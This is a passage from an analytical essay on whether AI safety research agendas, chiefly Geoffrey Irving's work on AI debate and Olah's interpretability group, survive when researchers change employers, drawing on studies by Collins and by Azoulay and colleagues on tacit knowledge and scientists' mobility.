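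| Time to working group | Less than three years | About a year | Immediate, but not specific to debate | A year at most | Team announced within two weeks |

The four-year gap at DeepMind is an estimate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he joined OpenAI in 2017, and UKTN reported that he stayed two years, so he probably left in 2019. His first DeepMind paper on debate appeared in November 2023. His team published related work on language models in 2022, and if that counts as a continuation, the gap shrinks to between two and three years.

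Researchers who moved alone were not always slower. Irving took 13 months at AISI, close to the year that interpretability took at Anthropic, even though Olah had joined a company run by former colleagues and Irving had joined a government institute to do other work.

### Work that needs few people

Debate may have survived partly because its theory takes few people and little compute to develop. The 2018 paper, the 2023 paper and the first version of the 2025 paper each had three authors. The proofs needed no large model or laboratory, so Irving could continue with a few collaborators wherever he worked. DeepMind's 2024 experiments, by contrast, took about 5 million calls to language models.

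But debate theory needed as few resources in 2020 as in 2023, and Irving still published none at DeepMind for about four years, so that doesn't explain the timing. He also didn't think of his research as needing few resources when he left for AISI.

Theory may be at a disadvantage in a company. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory on alignment. He attributed this to the success of experiments in machine learning over decades, which has taught researchers there to trust them. A company that thinks this way has little reason to replace a theorist who leaves.

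Interpretability shows the opposite pattern. Olah's group could start with toy models at Anthropic, but later needed the company's commercial models and the engineers who ran them. One person could have taken the ideas to a small nonprofit, but probably couldn't have run the later experiments there.

### What outsiders can learn from papers

Debate's proofs and open problems were public, so people who had never worked with Irving could use them. Three outside theorists corrected the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, and researchers at NYU built an experimental programme on the 2018 proposal.

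Research on how scientists learn from each other gives some reason to doubt that papers are enough. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Earlier designs failed at high pressure because the current arced through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending very short electrical pulses across the axis of the laser, but kept the design secret until 1970.

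Collins, a sociologist, chose this laser partly because success was easy to recognise. There were also few enough laboratories for him to interview people at every one. The equipment cost only about £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled that everyone who relied on written articles failed to build a working laser. A circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode, but not how short the connection had to be. People who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The long lead then had too much inductance, so it resisted the sudden change in current the laser needed. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

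Nobody succeeded with help from a go-between who had never built the laser, either. Collins called what the successful builders had learned *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people use but haven't written down, and sometimes can't.

Western scientists took 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. Collins (2001) blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge. He also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could help others reproduce the results, so better papers can supply some of the missing knowledge.

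Collins studied experimenters because their work is easier to observe, but he thought theory depends on tacit knowledge too. Even solving an equation relies on unwritten habits about when two written symbols mean the same thing. He didn't know how to study theorists directly, so his claim about them rests on argument rather than on findings from the laser study.

Debate research fits this distinction fairly well. Its proofs were clear enough for other theorists to find an error, while its experiments depended more on practical detail. For example, DeepMind's word limit for the critic came from trial runs, not from the 2018 theory. The researchers published the limit, so the next group doesn't have to rediscover it.

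The evidence from outsiders' experiments is less clear. The Harvard experiment may have failed partly because the researchers lacked know-how, but its small models may also have contributed. NYU's experiments went better, but the group had help from the original researchers. Neither case shows what a capable group could do with the papers alone.

Personal contact also has limits. Barnes and Christiano published the problem of obfuscated arguments, the main result of Irving's former team, in 2020, and Irving had commented on their drafts. Yet Irving, who carried the debate agenda forward, told 80,000 Hours that he didn't fully understand the problem until "a couple of years ago", which would be about 2024.

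Resolution's founders think researchers learn through long experience and close mentoring which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. A problem list puts some of that judgement in writing, so newcomers can see which questions an experienced researcher considers worth answering. It is less useful for deciding what to do when a question turns out to be badly posed.

### How a new host changes the work

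A researcher who moves alone has to find new collaborators, and their new employer usually hired them for its own reasons. Irving worked mainly on language models at DeepMind and on safety cases at AISI before he returned to debate. But AISI's priorities also improved the debate research, because the researchers had to spell out what a developer would have to prove in a safety case.

People who move with colleagues also adapt to the organisations they join. Olah's group switched from image models to language models at Anthropic. Resolution's founders avoided companies partly because of the pull towards urgent work on current models, and they acknowledge that this pull could affect their own organisation too. They hope to resist it by making a wide range of research part of the culture from the start and by supporting other independent groups.

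Economists have measured what happens to scientists' ideas when scientists outside AI change employers. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) followed 9,483 leading life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved between academic institutions at least 50 miles apart. They paired articles and patents from before each move with similar work by scientists who stayed, then compared how often people near the old and new institutions cited each item.

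After a scientist moved, researchers near the old institution cited the scientist's articles about as often as before, and researchers near the new one cited them much more. But patents from the old location cited the scientist's work less, especially work the scientist had patented. Academics therefore kept using published ideas after the scientist left, while industry seemed to benefit more from having the scientist nearby.

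That is encouraging for an agenda that moves with one person, since interest grows at the new host and doesn't fall at the old one. DeepMind's continued work on debate fits the pattern. But the study is only a loose guide to Irving's career. It left out scientists who went into industry or moved abroad, and he moved between companies, a government and a nonprofit in two countries. Many life scientists also take their whole laboratory with them, so some of these moves were probably closer to team moves. And citing an old article takes much less effort than continuing the research.

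### What a departing group leaves behind

Resolution's founders think a group in one building will make faster progress than several separate organisations. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only about six exchanges. People who talk every day can try many more combinations of ideas.

The earlier moves don't test this argument well. Most of Clarity stayed behind when Olah left, and it is unclear how many of Leike's colleagues followed him. Prover-estimator debate, one of the main advances in the theory, is a counterexample. Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras developed it while Irving worked for a different employer from the other two, though their collaboration had begun when all three were at DeepMind.

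Losing a team can damage an organization more than losing one researcher. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' resignations. DeepMind lost only Irving and went on to run debate experiments, whereas AISI lost several people who could have continued his work.

An agenda can end at an organisation even if its researchers don't leave together. OpenAI's debate researchers left at different times for different places, and nobody there continued the original programme. For the organisation, how many researchers leave probably matters more than whether they go to the same place.

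Continued support from management also matters. Several Circuits authors stayed at OpenAI after Olah left, yet their series of articles ended within months. DeepMind had already made amplified oversight one of its main research priorities when Irving left, so the researchers who stayed had a reason and a budget to continue.

### Would a company pick up the slack?

Irving said that if a safety researcher left a company for a government or nonprofit, the company would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. Companies already employ many such researchers, so he expected one more to add less there than elsewhere. He thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He also warned researchers against staying only because nobody else was pursuing their particular agenda.

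Geoffrey Irving's departure from DeepMind is the best test of his claim that a research agenda lasts better with a team, because he left alone and others stayed. DeepMind then ran more experiments on debate than it had while he was there, and trained a model to debate, which suggests he was right.

The theory, however, still depended partly on Irving after he left DeepMind. The main theoretical advance by DeepMind researchers in the next two years was prover-estimator debate, and he was one of its three authors. Brown-Cohen's 2026 paper was the first sign that this line of theory could advance without him, and most of its authors worked at universities.

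OpenAI is a poorer test because so many people left. It kept the idea of an AI critic but dropped the opposing AI that argues back. That could count as continuing the debate work if the main goal is to help people find errors, but not if the goal is to learn whether honesty wins a contest between two strong systems.

Irving's claim therefore holds better for a broad goal than for a specific method. A company that still wants to supervise stronger AI will probably assign someone to the problem, but that person may use a different method. This change is especially likely when a theorist leaves, because companies, as Irving himself observes, neglect theory.

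In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang tested how replaceable leading scientists are by studying the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They compared these co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. It was no larger for those whose collaborator had good connections to funders, so the economists concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

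A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), included outsiders who had never worked with the scientist who died. It looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked to 31,142 subfields of living scientists.

After a death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, while outsiders published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles to begin with, so the combined change is roughly

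$$0.11\times(-20.7\%)+0.89\times 8.6\%\approx +5\%.$$

This matches the economists' direct estimate of 5.2% for the whole subfield, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. The outsiders published about 38% more articles that ended up among the most cited 1%. But most of the growth came from articles that didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

For debate, this would mean that researchers keep working on the subject after its founder leaves but follow his approach less and less. Something like that happened at NYU, where Bowman's group kept the contest between two debaters but dropped the rule that narrows it to one disputed claim.

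The resemblance may be superficial, though. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hesitated to challenge leading scientists while they were alive, whereas Bowman's group thanked Irving for his help. Researchers who move can also keep working with former colleagues, unlike those who die, and Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published with Irving 18 months after he left DeepMind.

The economists warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or to very large projects, such as particle physics. Debate theory resembles pure mathematics in this respect, and training the strongest AI models is closer to particle physics. The studies are therefore better evidence that a field can outlast its leader than that debate would have outlasted its own.

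### Irving, the idea or the growth of the field

Debate may have survived because Irving kept working on it, because the idea was public and useful, or because scalable oversight research grew widely and debate grew with it. All three explanations may be partly true, but they fit different parts of the record.

Irving's persistence best explains why the theoretical work on debate lasted. He co-authored the main protocols of 2018, 2023 and 2025, and was one of the main researchers on the 2020 experiments that produced cross-examination. His co-authors changed almost completely over those years. It is hard to see who else would have connected the OpenAI work to the later protocols at DeepMind and AISI.

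Geoffrey Irving's involvement accounts for much less of the experimental work. Researchers at NYU, Anthropic and later DeepMind ran debate experiments without him as an author. The timing of these experiments followed the progress of language models rather than his job changes. Researchers could start from the published 2018 proposal once they had models that could argue.

The growth of the field explains why so many of them wanted to. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all plan to rely on some form of scalable oversight, combined with character training and monitoring. He also believes, though he said he isn't certain, that companies have trained their reasoning models partly on models' judgements of their own work. As models do more of the judging, companies have more reason to study methods that might keep those judgements honest.

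Comparing debate with iterated amplification could help separate debate's merits from the field's general growth. Amplification is slightly older, equally public and aimed at the same problem, but its originator turned to other work. If researchers took up amplification as often as debate over the same years, the field's growth would probably explain most of debate's following. If they took up debate much more often, that would suggest either that debate was more useful or that Irving's continued work on it helped.

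Most likely, Irving kept work on the theory going, while public papers and better models made the experiments possible. General concern about supervising AI brought in most of the money, since both the Alignment Project and Resolution's grant cover much more than debate. If Irving had dropped the subject in 2019, people would probably still be testing debates between language models, but with much less theory about when the honest debater should win.

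### Why five moves can't settle the question

Debate and interpretability are easy to study because work on them continued after their researchers changed organizations. When an agenda ends after such a move, there may be only a last paper and no announcement. Comparing only agendas known to have continued therefore makes moving look safer than it is.

Irving's four colleagues on the debate work who left OpenAI mostly chose other subjects, so their moves don't count as four failed attempts to continue debate elsewhere. But their choices suggest that researchers often leave an agenda behind when they change jobs, even one they helped to create.

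The sample is also only five moves, and they overlap. Irving made three of them, three began at OpenAI, and two ended at Anthropic. One unusual person or company could account for much of the pattern. The economists who studied scientists' deaths had hundreds of cases and thousands of comparison subfields.

They also studied events that the scientists hadn't planned, whereas Irving chose his moves. He went to AISI mainly for policy work, so the delay there may reflect his priorities in 2024 more than the difficulty of moving alone.

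These cases are hard to compare fairly, mainly because they differ in the kind of research as well as the number of people who moved. Irving's two solo moves led to theory, which a few people can do almost anywhere. The two moves to Anthropic involved experimental research at a company that could train large models. If interpretability grew faster than debate, the reason may be colleagues, computing power or a subject that produced visible results sooner.

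It would help to separate these causes if a lone researcher had successfully moved an expensive experimental programme, or if a team had moved a body of theory. Resolution comes close to the second case, but it has far more money than debate researchers had before. Even if debate does well there, it will be hard to tell how much the team contributed.
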